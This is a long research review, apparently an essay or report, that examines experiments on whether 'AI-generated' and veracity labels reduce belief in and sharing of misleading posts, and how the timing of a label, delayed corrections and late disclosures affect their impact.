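Most of the late tags' advantage over concurrent ones came from the true headlines. For false headlines, late tags lowered belief by 0.12 points and concurrent tags by 0.08, a difference that could be due to chance. A platform that labels only synthetic images has no equivalent of the "true" tag, so the more relevant finding for its labels is the weaker one, that late tags on false headlines did no worse than concurrent tags.

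Brashier and colleagues think late tags worked as feedback, because participants had just committed to a rating and learning whether they were right made the tag memorable. They acknowledge that people who scroll through a feed without judging each item may form weaker impressions, which would reduce the advantage. Their late tag appeared on the next screen, whereas someone who saw the Paris picture on Sunday might not have read a fact-check until Monday. The researchers suggest that a longer delay could even help, as it sometimes does with feedback in learning, but they did not test one.

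The success of late tags is compatible with continued influence. The control group in these experiments also read the false headlines, so there was no baseline for measuring how much of their influence remained after tagging. The 1992 warehouse experiment included such a baseline, and both corrected groups remained well above it.

Some evidence seems to favour early notices, but it comes from a different kind of notice, a warning that people might have been misled. *How do forewarnings and post-warnings affect misinformation reliance?* (Buczel, Siwiak and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 337 participants. A warning before the false information reduced reliance on it, but warnings between the false information and its retraction, or just before the test, had no detectable effect.

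These warnings were general advice to be careful, given in addition to a retraction, whereas Brashier and colleagues tagged particular headlines as true or false. Readers can use a general warning to read more critically only if they see it before they finish, but they can still use a verdict on a particular item afterwards. An "AI-generated" label on a picture is somewhere between the two, because it identifies the item but leaves the viewer to decide what that means for the claim.

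### Days and weeks later

Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, also compared warnings shown before, with and after false headlines, but tested people immediately and again two weeks later. The main analyses covered the 418 people who completed both surveys. Participants saw twelve true headlines and three invented for the study, and a warning identified each invented story as made up. The late-warning group rated each headline before the warning appeared, so their first ratings measure how believable the stories were without one.

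The forewarning had a large immediate effect, lowering belief on a five-point scale by 1.28 points for false headlines that suited the reader's party and by 0.73 for those that did not. After two weeks, belief in the forewarned group was only 0.14 points lower than in the late-warning group, a difference that could be due to chance. The group with concurrent warnings believed the false headlines 0.29 points more than the forewarned group did. In the end, participants judged an average of 1.36 of the three false headlines to be true, and the timing of the warning did not significantly affect that number.

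Everyone had received a warning by the second survey, so it cannot show whether the warnings still had any effect. It does show that receiving the warning earlier made little difference two weeks later. Brashier and colleagues' experiments and this one gave different results for forewarnings, but concurrent notices did not outperform late ones in either study when people rated the false headlines again a week or more later. The main drawback of a late notice may therefore be that people believe the story, and may share it, until the notice arrives.

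A larger problem is that the effects of corrections fade. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* reports two panel experiments with 6,983 participants, in which the effects of fact-checks mostly wore off within two weeks. The experiments did not find durable "belief echoes", the attitudes that a corrected claim can leave behind. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, belief in false headlines also rose again after every kind of correction, though it stayed below the level of people who had never received one. Belief stayed lowest after corrections that gave both the false and the true details and labelled each as such.

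Forgetting accounts for at least part of the return of belief in misinformation after it is corrected. In *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, Swire-Thompson and co-authors had 612 people rate 16 false and 16 true statements. They then told some participants which statements were true and which were false, and tested belief and memory immediately and a month later. The correlation between what people believed and what they remembered about a statement's accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.82 over the month. It's hard to be sure whether forgetting causes the change in belief or the reverse, since a person who has come to believe a statement may guess that the experimenters had presented it as true.

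Repeating a falsehood to correct it seems to do more good than harm. *Fake news reminders and veracity labels differentially benefit memory and belief accuracy* (Kemp, Loaiza and Wahlheim, 2022) reports two experiments in which reminders of a fake headline improved people's memory and the accuracy of their beliefs.

But people can come to rely more on false information even when they remember its correction. In Buczel and colleagues' 2024 experiments, participants relied on the false information more after seven days than at the first test, although they still remembered the retraction. *Do the protective effects last?* (Buczel, Siwiak and colleagues, 2025) tested an alternative explanation combined with either a forewarning or inoculation. The protection again weakened within about a week while people remembered the correction, though the statistical evidence for this was mixed with inoculation.

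The difference may come from what the researchers measured. Swire-Thompson and co-authors asked people directly whether a statement was true, while Buczel and colleagues measured how much people used the false information in their reasoning, when they may not think of the correction. A week after reading a label, someone could therefore still say that the picture was AI-generated, yet rely on it more in her reasoning than she did on the first day.

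In the second experiment of *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, people gave more answers that fit a false cause after a week than they had at first, including people who had never read about that cause. As they forgot the story, they may have given whatever answers seemed plausible. A researcher who tested only corrected readers at both times would have mistaken this general increase for the return of a false belief. When the researchers compared the groups, they found no continued influence.

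### A misleading article with ChatGPT's name on it

Most of these corrections addressed a claim rather than its source. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested both kinds of notice on AI-written text. They had ChatGPT write a deliberately one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. In the first experiment, 603 American adults read either this article or, as a baseline, an unrelated one about a retired radio host, then rated their agreement with statements about economic policy.

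Some readers saw a human author's name on the misleading article, and others saw ChatGPT's. The instructions repeated the source twice in bold, so it would have been hard to miss. The article shifted readers' reasoning in both groups, with no significant difference between them. ChatGPT's name was in effect a provenance label shown with the article, and it did not protect readers from the article's influence.

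Two other notices about the source were no more effective. Before reading the article, one group read a passage explaining that AI systems can reproduce human biases and invent facts. This lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. Another group finished the article and then read ChatGPT's own disclaimer that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The disclaimer changed neither their trust nor their reasoning.

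In the second experiment, debunking the article's content after people had read it reduced its influence. Only combining this debunking with the earlier passage about AI removed the influence entirely. People's distrust of AI seems to have helped once they also had specific reasons to reject the argument.

The disclaimer differs from a late "AI-generated" label because its readers knew from the start that ChatGPT wrote the article, and no group learned this only afterwards. There is also good reason to expect a provenance label to have a larger effect on how people judge a picture. An argument about taxes is equally strong whether ChatGPT or an economist makes it, so readers could reasonably keep considering it after learning who wrote it. But a supposed news photograph is worth little as evidence once viewers know it is AI-generated.

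## What labels do when they are shown with an AI-generated image

Experiments that show an "AI-generated" label together with an image suggest that the label has a modest effect, which limits how much effect a label can lose by arriving late. Most people accept that AI made the image. They usually believe the accompanying claim a little less, though in some experiments their belief does not change. They remain about as willing to share the post.

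### Belief about how the image was made

Labels most clearly affect what people believe about an image's origin. *It Works When It Works* reports two online experiments with political images, in which labels made people think humans were less involved in creating an image. This happened whether or not AI had made the image, so people seem to have accepted the labels without checking them against the picture.

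Bünzli and Eppler (2026), in *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*, showed American adults synthetic pictures of floods, wildfires and hurricanes, some labelled "created by artificial intelligence". Of the roughly 500 people in the labelled group, 34 failed to identify the picture as AI-generated. In the unlabelled group, 148 people took it for a photograph, although the pictures looked somewhat stylised.

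People have to notice a label before they can accept it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) used a small banner below each image, and some participants said they had missed it at first glance. A more prominent label might help, but design also affects whether people trust it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that Gamage and colleagues compared ten label designs and found that all of them led people to think AI had generated or edited the content, but that people trusted some more than others.

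### Belief that the event happened

Wittenberg and colleagues tested several label wordings in two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. The first experiment used 14 such posts and the second 29. Participants said how likely they were to engage with the post, completed an unrelated task, and then rated their belief in the post's main claim on a five-point scale.

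In the first experiment, with 3,223 people, the "AI-Generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, which would move a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile. "False" lowered belief by 0.23 standard deviations and "Manipulated" by 0.27, but only "Manipulated" had a significantly larger effect than "AI-Generated".

A German experiment found a larger effect for the same label wording. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 Instagram users twelve posts each, half with AI-generated or AI-altered images and half with genuine news photographs. In the labelled groups, three of the six AI images carried a label. Participants said whether the event in each image had taken place. The researchers call this perceived authenticity, but the question is about claim belief. An "AI-generated" label lowered claim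 belief by 0.27 standard deviations.

Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, found that labels had no significant overall effect among 1,018 Dutch adults. They used Grok, the image generator on X, to make ten pictures for false posts about climate change and immigration. One showed the Frisian Islands under water, and another refugees pitching tents in a public park. Each participant saw one post for at least twelve seconds. The post had either no label or a label attributed to an AI system, to independent fact-checkers, or to other users through a community note. All three labels stated that AI had created the picture and that the claim was misleading.

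On a seven-point scale, participants' average agreement that the event had occurred was 3.07 without a label, 2.84 with the label from an AI system, 2.76 with the fact-check and 2.69 with the community note. Their average rating of the picture's credibility was 3.72 without a label, and 3.50, 3.46 and 3.33 with the three labels in the same order. Weikmann and colleagues conclude that labels were ineffective across the two topics combined. But in standard deviations (see the table below), the falls in belief are similar to the one Wittenberg and colleagues found for "AI-Generated". With about 250 people in each group, the Dutch experiment could easily have missed effects of this size.

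| Experiment | Label | Change in claim belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues, first | "AI-Generated" | −0.14 |
| Wittenberg and colleagues, first | "False" | −0.23 |
| Wittenberg and colleagues, first | "Manipulated" | −0.27 |
| Wittenberg and colleagues, second | "AI-generated" and "misleading" together | −0.34 |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | "AI-generated" | −0.27 |
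| Pawelczyk and colleagues | "Misleading", with text that also named AI | −0.28 |
| Weikmann and colleagues | AI system as source | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Weikmann and colleagues | Fact-checkers as source | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Weikmann and colleagues | Community note | −0.19 (not significant) |

The figures for Weikmann and colleagues come from dividing the differences between their averages by the standard deviation of all the answers.

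The community note did significantly lower average agreement on the immigration posts, from 3.31 to 2.56. It also reduced the picture's credibility most among people with strong anti-immigration attitudes. The discomfort account predicts the opposite, since the pictures suited these people's views. But they had also found the pictures more credible to begin with, so their ratings had more room to fall. The result also needs replication because it comes from one topic and one of three labels.

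Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured how labels changed the share of claims people judged correctly. Each participant judged 24 posts, six for each combination of a human-made or AI-generated image with a true or false claim. Labelled images had the words "AI-Generated" in the top right corner. When an AI-generated image accompanied a false claim, people correctly rejected the claim 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one, so the label prevented about one in six mistakes.

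The unlabelled posts deceived few people, perhaps because the researchers had told participants to identify false claims. People scrolling through a feed are probably less suspicious, so a label might correct more false beliefs, but they are also more likely to overlook it.

In *It Works When It Works*, labels changed people's beliefs about who or what had made the images but had no effect on how true they thought the images were. The estimated effects of a plain "AI-generated" label therefore range from zero to about a quarter of a standard deviation.

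None of these experiments included people who read the caption without seeing the image, so there is no baseline for calculating residual influence. A fall of 0.14 standard deviations could be most of the image's effect beyond that of the caption, or only a small part of it. A label may also have a small effect because the image had persuaded few people.

### Why "AI-generated" and "misleading" have different effects

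A veracity label directly warns viewers to doubt the claim. With a provenance label, viewers have to infer for themselves that the image no longer supports the caption. Some will not make that inference, and others may assume that the picture was only an illustration.

Participants in Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment rated the label "AI-Generated" as more helpful than "False" for understanding how the content was made (by 0.38 standard deviations), but less helpful for knowing whether it was true (by 0.15 standard deviations).

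The second experiment, with 4,356 people, tested the two kinds of information separately and together, using labels that said the image was "generated using artificial intelligence", that it "could mislead people", or both. Judging by the published averages, the AI statement alone lowered belief in the claim by about 0.23 standard deviations, and the warning alone lowered it by about 0.21. Together they lowered it by 0.34, less than the 0.44 expected if the effects added up, though the difference could be due to chance.

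The overlap was clearer when participants rated the credibility of the image itself. By the same calculation, the statement about AI lowered credibility by about 0.33 and the warning by about 0.24, but the two together lowered it by only 0.38. Many viewers probably inferred from "AI-generated" that the post might mislead them, so an explicit warning added little.

The wording of a veracity label also seems to matter. The warning "could mislead people" is vaguer than the verdict "false" and gives no reason. In the second experiment, participants rated the statement about AI as more helpful than this warning for judging whether the content was true.

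Pawelczyk and colleagues found almost identical effects for the labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading", and they suggest that users treat any label as a general sign to be careful. But the explanatory text under "Misleading" also said that AI had generated the media. Their comparison therefore shows that adding a warning to a statement about AI made no detectable difference, but not how a warning alone would perform. The Dutch experiment doesn't show this either, because all of its labels contained both messages.

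Veracity labels, then, have a small measured advantage in their effect on belief in the claim, and it depends on the wording. Their advantage is clearer in what people say they would do with the post.

### Willingness to share

In Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, the "AI-Generated" label changed people's stated willingness to share a post by −0.04 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from zero. The other three labels all reduced it, including "Artificial", which described the content as edited or digitally altered without mentioning AI. In the second experiment, the effect of "AI-Generated" was −0.07, again not significant, and the other labels had smaller effects than in the first.

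A likely reason the label changed belief but not sharing is that people share posts for many reasons besides thinking them true, such as finding them funny. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that reputation matters too. Someone who shares a post marked "misleading" risks looking dishonest or foolish, whereas "AI-generated" is less of an accusation. Fading memory cannot explain the difference, because participants answered the questions about sharing before the questions about belief.

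Most other studies had similar results. *It Works When It Works* found that labels did not change people's intentions to engage with the content. Two experiments with AI-generated videos, *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust* and *From AI labels to trust*, found that labels made the videos seem less authentic but had no direct effect on people's willingness to share them.

However, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found, in two survey experiments with 11,044 participants, that labels made people less willing to share political news posts. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms apply labels under European law, also cites recent work in which engagement with AI-labelled content fell. A small reduction would be compatible with both these results and those that showed no clear effect. Wittenberg and colleagues' second experiment, for example,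 could not rule out a fall of up to 0.18 standard deviations.

### When people believe the label

Average effects include both people who believed a label and people who missed or distrusted it. Two experiments checked whether participants had accepted the label, and in both, some of the content's influence was not reduced at all.

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) asked each of 1,601 Americans about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Participants then read an AI-written message in favour of the policy. The researchers told some of them that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

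Participants' support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of those who received information about the author, 92.0% believed that information, but it made no significant difference to their opinions. The estimated difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Even at the lower end of that range, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the message's effect. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it.

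Like the finding on the ChatGPT article about taxes, this result gives little reason to expect the same for a fake news photograph, because the messages relied on evidence, the researchers had corrected the factual errors in them, and the label called the AI an expert.

News reports depend more on trust in their producers, because readers usually cannot check the facts themselves. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment with a representative sample of British adults, in which an AI label on a news article made it seem less accurate but had few wider effects.

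A picture can also affect people without serving as proof. Bünzli and Eppler's experiment, with a final sample of 1,494 participants, included a group who read an appeal for climate action with no picture, a baseline that the experiments on false posts lack. Compared with that baseline, the labelled picture raised negative emotions such as fear, sadness and guilt by an estimated 1.11 points on seven-point scales. The unlabelled picture raised them by 1.07 among people who thought it was a photograph and by 1.10 among those who suspected AI or were unsure. The label therefore removed almost none of the emotional effect, a residual influence of about 1, even though the researchers had excluded everyone who failed to recognise the labelled picture as synthetic.

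The label did reduce trust in the sender, which was 0.60 points lower among people who saw the labelled picture than among those who read only the text. People who felt the negative emotions more strongly were more willing to accept personal sacrifices for the climate. But the picture also made people feel pressured, and those who resented this or trusted the sender less were less willing to make sacrifices. These reactions seem to have roughly cancelled out. Average willingness was 4.6 with the labelled picture and 4.8 with text alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

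These pictures showed disasters that might happen in fictional cities, and people can reasonably fear a possible flood even after learning that the picture of it is synthetic. Anger at rioters who supposedly stripped an elderly couple depends much more on whether the event occurred, so a label might reduce that anger more than it reduced the fear of flooding. Still, the experiment shows that people can correctly identify a picture as AI-generated and react to it as strongly as people who take it for a photograph.

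### Doubt about true posts

Labels can make people doubt true claims as well as false ones. In *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, labels reduced belief in political news posts with AI-generated images even when the claims were true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found the same with other true posts, such as one announcing that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of the series *Wednesday*. They had found too few true posts with AI images on fact-checking sites, so they rewrote the captions of false ones to make them true.

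An earlier experiment on embedded records of an image's origin had similar results. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 595 social media users saw this information in a simulated feed. The information lowered trust in deceptive media, but under some circumstances it also lowered trust in truthful media.

Some of this doubt is justified, since a viewer who discounts the picture should believe even a true claim only as much as someone who read the caption alone. Believing it less than that is a mistake, but these experiments had no caption-only group, so they cannot show whether people did.

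Research on headlines suggests that people may infer too much from an "AI-generated" label. Wittenberg and colleagues cite a study in which the label made readers rate both true and false headlines as less accurate, because they assumed that AI had fabricated the entire story. Someone who makes the same assumption about a labeled picture may think that its caption is also made up.

People may react less negatively to an AI-generated image if the publisher explains why it used AI. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of labels in social media feeds, Li and Lu found that people responded better to generated news images when the publisher said it was protecting someone's privacy than when it said it was saving money. Generated images still lowered trust in the organisation compared with photographs.

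### Belief in unlabelled posts

Labels can also change how people judge posts that don't carry them. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, participants who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims in posts with human-made images, such as the claim that a previously unknown species had appeared in Chernobyl. In one of the two groups that saw labels, a third of these posts were wrongly labeled "AI-Generated", but that should have lowered belief in them. The researchers suggest that people may have assumed the platform would label anything false, or that the labels drew their attention away from older kinds of deception.

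Overall, the labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The average score, on a scale where 0 means guessing, was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. The difference was only just statistically significant. Even so, 75.7% of participants who had seen the labels wanted them on real platforms.

The implied authenticity effect occurs when unlabelled images seem more authentic because other images carry AI labels. Pawelczyk and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to test it. After seeing a label, people believed more strongly in the events shown in unlabelled images, by 0.057 standard deviations, or 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. This increase was about a fifth of the direct effect of a label.

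Small increases in belief can add up when most posts have no label. In this experiment, each participant in the labelled groups saw three labelled images and nine unlabelled ones. The labels lowered belief by about 0.09 per labelled image, or 0.27 in total, and the increases across the unlabelled images could have totalled as much as 0.17. But six of those nine were genuine photographs, for which more belief was an improvement. The estimated increase was 0.024 for the genuine photographs and 0.011 for the unlabelled AI images, though the experiment was too small to show that these differed.

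Other studies disagree about whether the effect exists. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that labelling only some content made the rest seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall effect and attributes this to two opposing influences: labelled images implied that later unlabelled ones were authentic, but also made people more sceptical in general. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover when they tested headlines instead of images.

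If both influences are real, the results could differ because the balance between them differs. A feed with a few prominent labels might lead people to assume that the platform has checked everything, while one full of labels might remind them how common synthetic images are, so a single estimate is unlikely to hold for every platform. The studies also measured different outcomes. *It Works When It Works* measured whether people thought a human had made the image, while Pawelczyk and colleagues asked participants whether the event had happened.

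An image that is labelled late first circulates without a label. If other images in the feed already carry labels, people may at first believe the fake slightly more than they would on a platform without labels, leaving more belief for the late label to reduce. The best available estimate of that extra belief is Pawelczyk and colleagues' 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

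## Experiments that label or correct an image after it has been seen

Testing whether a late label works less well than a concurrent one requires putting the same label on the same image and varying only when people see the label. The main experiment of this kind used photographs that the researchers had doctored by hand. They concluded that a late label worked as well as a concurrent one and that the fake pictures had no continued influence. Their data give fair support to the conclusion about timing but very little to the one about continued influence.

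### The Picture-O-Meter

Shen and colleagues ran the experiment in 2017 with 2,440 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw one of three fake news photographs, which the researchers had made by cropping, changing and combining pictures. One showed a genetically modified mouse. Each photograph had a false one-line caption. It appeared to come either from the New York Times, with many likes and shares, or from an unknown Twitter user, with few.

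The label was a dial called the Picture-O-Meter. It pointed either to "Un-altered", with a note that the picture was original and untouched, or to "Altered", with a note that it was fake and manipulated. A line of text attributed the verdict to experts, software or other people on the internet. All three pictures were fakes, so the "Un-altered" label was always wrong.

People in the concurrent groups saw the dial on the same screen as the picture and rated the picture once. People in the post-exposure groups rated the picture without a label, answered other questions, then saw the picture again with the dial beside it and gave a second rating. The researchers placed the two ratings as far apart as they could, but the whole survey took about five minutes. A control group of 157 people never saw the dial.

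Participants rated how believable, original, authentic, fake, manipulated and retouched the picture seemed, and the researchers averaged the six answers into a credibility score from 1 to 7. The average score was 3.69 without a label, 2.53 with the label "Altered" and 3.72 with "Un-altered". Whether the post seemed to come from the New York Times or from a stranger made no significant difference.

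In the post-exposure groups, people rated the picture 0.83 points lower after seeing the "Altered" label. Their second ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who had seen the same label with the picture, F(1, 978) = 1.96, p = .16. Shen and colleagues inferred from this that the false impression had disappeared once people saw the label.

| Label | Change in the late group's own ratings | Difference between all labelled ratings and the control group | Gap between late and concurrent groups, in standard deviations (95% interval) |
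|---|---|---|---|
| "Altered" | −0.83 | −1.16 | 0.09 (−0.04 to 0.21) |
| "Un-altered" | +0.33 | +0.03 | 0.04 (−0.08 to 0.16) |

The last column comes from the published test statistics. Readers cannot tell from these statistics which group gave the higher ratings, so the table shows both gaps as positive.

The fall of 0.83 and the difference of 1.16 have different starting points, so comparing them does not show that a late label is over a quarter less effective. The published averages imply that people in the late groups rated the pictures about 3.3 or 3.4 before they saw any label, while the control group rated them 3.69. The control group came from an earlier study, and an average from 157 people is imprecise.

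The lower starting point also weakens the case that viewers already assumed the pictures were genuine. People in the late group raised their ratings by 0.33 points when they saw the "Un-altered" label, so they cannot all have been sure the pictures were genuine. The unlabelled averages were also below the scale's midpoint of 4. Many viewers seem to have been unsure about these pictures, so a late label had less belief to correct than it would have with a picture that nearly everyone accepts.

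### How large a gap the experiment could have missed

A p-value of .16 means that if timing made no difference, about one such experiment in six would produce a gap at least this large. That is a reason not to claim a difference, but it doesn't show that the two placements have the same effect.

The published statistics are enough to estimate how unequal they might be. The degrees of freedom imply 518 people in the late "Altered" group and 462 in the concurrent one. The standardised gap is then

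√(F × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)) = √(1.96 × (1/518 + 1/462)) ≈ 0.09

with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.21. Assuming equal groups gives the same figures. On the seven-point scale, where one standard deviation was about 1.8 points, the gap is 0.16 points and the interval runs from −0.07 to 0.39. If the late group was the one that gave the higher ratings, a true gap of 0.39 would mean that lateness had cost the label a third of its 1.16-point effect, or nearly half of the 0.83-point effect.

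To show that two treatments work equally well, researchers use an equivalence test. They choose the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then check whether the data rule out anything bigger. The two placements just pass with a limit of 0.2 standard deviations, which many psychologists would call a small effect (p = .04), but clearly fail with a limit of 0.1 (p = .44).

Whether 0.2 is a sensible limit depends on the size of the label's effect. The "Altered" label lowered credibility by about 0.64 standard deviations, so a loss of 0.2 would leave most of its effect. But in the experiments with labels shown at the same time as AI-generated images, the "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the claim by no more than 0.27 standard deviations, so a loss of 0.2 could remove most or all of its effect.

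The average gap may also hide opposite patterns for different kinds of label. An "Altered" verdict from software reduced credibility more when it appeared after the picture than with it, while a verdict from people worked better with the picture. This would matter in practice because late verdicts often come from people, such as fact-checkers. However, Shen and colleagues found the pattern in an exploratory analysis, after merging "experts" and "other people" into one category, so it should be replicated before anyone designs labels around it.

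Shen and colleagues excluded 301 people who could not say afterwards what the dial had shown. These failures were not equally common in the two placements, so the people who remained may no longer have been comparable. Shen and colleagues report more failures in the late groups, yet 1,050 people remained in those groups and 932 in the concurrent ones, which would be easier to explain if the concurrent groups had had more failures. If people do overlook late labels more often, an analysis restricted to people who remembered the label leaves out this disadvantage of labelling late.

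### Timing is not the same as continued influence

Even if labels shown after an image had exactly the same effect as labels shown with it, that would not show that the images had stopped influencing people, because everyone who saw a label also saw the image.

Shen and colleagues contrast their finding with research on text, in which false beliefs tend to linger. But in the warehouse experiments, a delayed correction also worked about as well as an immediate one, and much of the false detail's influence remained after both. The Picture-O-Meter experiment had no group that never saw the pictures, so its results are consistent with the pictures having either no remaining influence or a large one.

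The ratings could not have provided that comparison anyway, because nobody can judge the credibility of a picture they have never seen. The words original, authentic, fake, manipulated and retouched all describe how a picture came about, so the score mostly measures origin belief. Someone who has just read that a picture is fake and manipulated, and believes it, can hardly call it original. The woman who accepts that ChatGPT made the Paris picture but still judges the French government by it would give it a very low score, and the label would appear to have worked on her.

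Even on this measure, participants did not fully accept the label. Everyone in the final analysis correctly remembered what the dial had shown, yet the average rating after "Altered" was 2.53 on a scale that starts at 1. Some people avoid the ends of a scale, but others probably doubted the label, which is a different problem from continued influence.

The method of rating may also have affected the timing comparison. In the Picture-O-Meter experiment, people in the late groups had already rated the picture a few minutes before they saw the label, and the other groups had not. Some may have stuck to their first rating to seem consistent, which would make the late label look weaker. Others may have guessed that the researchers expected a change. Or the label may have worked as feedback on the first rating, as Brashier and colleagues suggested for late tags on headlines.

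Participants also saw the picture again when they saw the late label. A fact-check that reprints the image gives readers the same second look, but a notice that only mentions an earlier post requires them to recall the picture and connect it with the words.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They note that the label followed the picture by only a few minutes, perhaps before any false belief was strong enough to linger, and that people saw the unlabelled picture just once. They call for experiments with repeated exposure and longer delays. In an appendix, they add that three pictures are too few to generalise from, that Mechanical Turk workers may differ from the general population, and that the three unmarked positions in the middle of the dial might have confused people.

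It is hard to tell whether "AI-generated" would work better or worse than "Altered" if it were shown equally late. It might work better because someone who learns that a photograph was edited can suppose that most of it is real, while a fully synthetic picture has no real part. But it could also work worse, because the dial labeled the picture fake, a much blunter accusation than "AI-generated". In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiment with labels shown at the same time as the image, "Manipulated" lowered belief in the claim about twice as much as "AI-Generated" did.

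### False headlines with AI-generated pictures

A more recent experiment did use AI-generated images and asked about belief in a claim, but it used a different kind of correction. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) analysed the answers of 212 Americans to 40 headlines, each paired with a picture. Half were true headlines with real photographs. The other half were false headlines that the researchers wrote to go with pictures made with the image generator Midjourney. These covered subjects such as animals, accidents and natural disasters, and avoided politics and health to reduce the influence of existing attitudes.

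Participants first rated how realistic and surprising each picture was and how strongly it supported its headline. They then saw the pairs again and rated their belief in each headline from 0 to 10. The corrections then showed each headline without its picture, together with a statement that it was true or false. Finally, participants rated the headlines again, still without pictures.

Average belief in the false headlines fell from 4.14 before the corrections to 2.13 afterwards. This shows that labeling a headline false after people have seen it can undo much of their belief in it, even when it was shown with a synthetic picture. It doesn't show what a provenance label would do, because the correction didn't mention the picture or AI. A participant could accept that a headline was false and still believe its picture was a real photograph of something else.

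The two averages also don't measure residual influence. That would require a comparison group that read the headlines but never saw the pictures. If that group gave the false headlines an average of 3, the correction would have left belief below the baseline, which is right for a verdict of "false" but would be too low for an "AI-generated" label.

For the last question, Guo and colleagues asked people to judge the headlines on the basis of the corrections they had just read. This reminded participants to apply the corrections, which tends to hide continued influence. Participants also had 40 verdicts to keep apart, so some of the remaining belief may have come from mixing them up.

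Guo and colleagues tested whether convincing pictures are harder to correct. Before the corrections, people believed a headline 0.36 points more for every extra point of realism they saw in its picture, and 0.29 points more for every extra point of evidence they saw in it. After the corrections, these figures were 0.02 and 0.01, neither significantly different from zero. The researchers conclude that corrections work about equally well whatever the picture is like.

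Their statistical model makes this conclusion look stronger than it is. It compares headlines that a person had initially believed equally, so it removes any influence a realistic picture had by raising initial belief. Guo and colleagues report that for each extra point of belief before the correction, people kept 0.17 points after it. Multiplying this by the 0.36-point rise in initial belief for each point of realism gives about 0.06 points of lasting belief per point of realism.

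A picture that looked five points more realistic would therefore be associated with about 1.8 points more belief before the correction and 0.3 points more afterwards, so about a sixth of the extra belief would remain. This estimate is rough, and the pictures may not have caused the whole difference. Participants rated the realism themselves, and generally trusting people may both rate pictures as realistic and give up a belief less readily. The estimate does suggest that a convincing picture leaves more belief after a correction, even if the correction removes the same share of belief for every picture.

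About a week later, participants tried to remember whether each headline was true or false according to the corrections. On a scale where 10 meant a confident correct answer and 5 meant no recollection, the published model implies an average of about 7.5 for false headlines. The realism of the picture again made no detectable difference once initial belief was held constant. But people who had believed a headline more at first remembered its correction less well, by 0.16 points for each point of belief.

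This is the pattern one would worry about under the retrieval account, because the people who most need the correction would be the first to forget it. But guessing could be a more mundane explanation. Someone who has forgotten the verdict may guess that a plausible headline was true, and the headlines she finds plausible are the ones she believed in the first place. The researchers asked only about memory after a week, so they cannot say how much people believed the headlines by then. They also left out the pictures, although synthetic images often reappear on social media and might revive a belief that the headline alone does not.

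Memory for a label is probably worse outside such experiments. Guo and colleagues' participants had to rate how surprising they found each correction, which made them think about it. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults a news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image. Some AI images carried a label, and some photographs carried a credit. Participants were poor at recalling afterwards where the picture had come from.

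### Learning later that a trusted source used AI

A late notice can also change what people think of whoever published the content. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues (2025) showed 1,500 American adults four posts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The posts, mostly captioned pictures, covered antibiotics, strep throat, melanoma and hearing loss. They were accurate and, as far as the researchers knew, made without AI.

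Some participants saw a badge and a caption stating that AI had generated or edited each post. Others saw a statement that no AI was involved, or nothing about AI. The late group saw all four posts without any mention of AI, then read that, according to recent news reports, the CDC had been using generative AI to make posts like these and had decided not to disclose it.

Late disclosure lowered ratings of the agency's trustworthiness by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale, compared with hearing nothing about AI or reading a denial. Early disclosure lowered them by 0.01 points. The late group also thought the agency was less transparent than the early groups did.

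These figures don't isolate the effect of timing, because the early badge was a voluntary statement by the CDC, whereas the late notice accused the agency of hiding something. People might have reacted just as badly if the accusation had come before the posts, and much less badly to a late notice without an accusation. Combining late timing with an accusation makes sense for Long and colleagues' purpose, which was to show what happens when an organisation tries to hide its use of AI and fails.

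The experiment also cannot show whether the late notice made people doubt the health advice, because participants rated each post's credibility before they read the notice. Early disclosure slightly lowered the credibility ratings, by 0.18 points, and also reduced learning. The coefficient for learning corresponds to 17% lower odds of answering a question correctly, although Long and colleagues describe it as 17% less information retained. Participants answered about 79% of the questions correctly on average, so the lower odds amount to a drop of roughly three percentage points.

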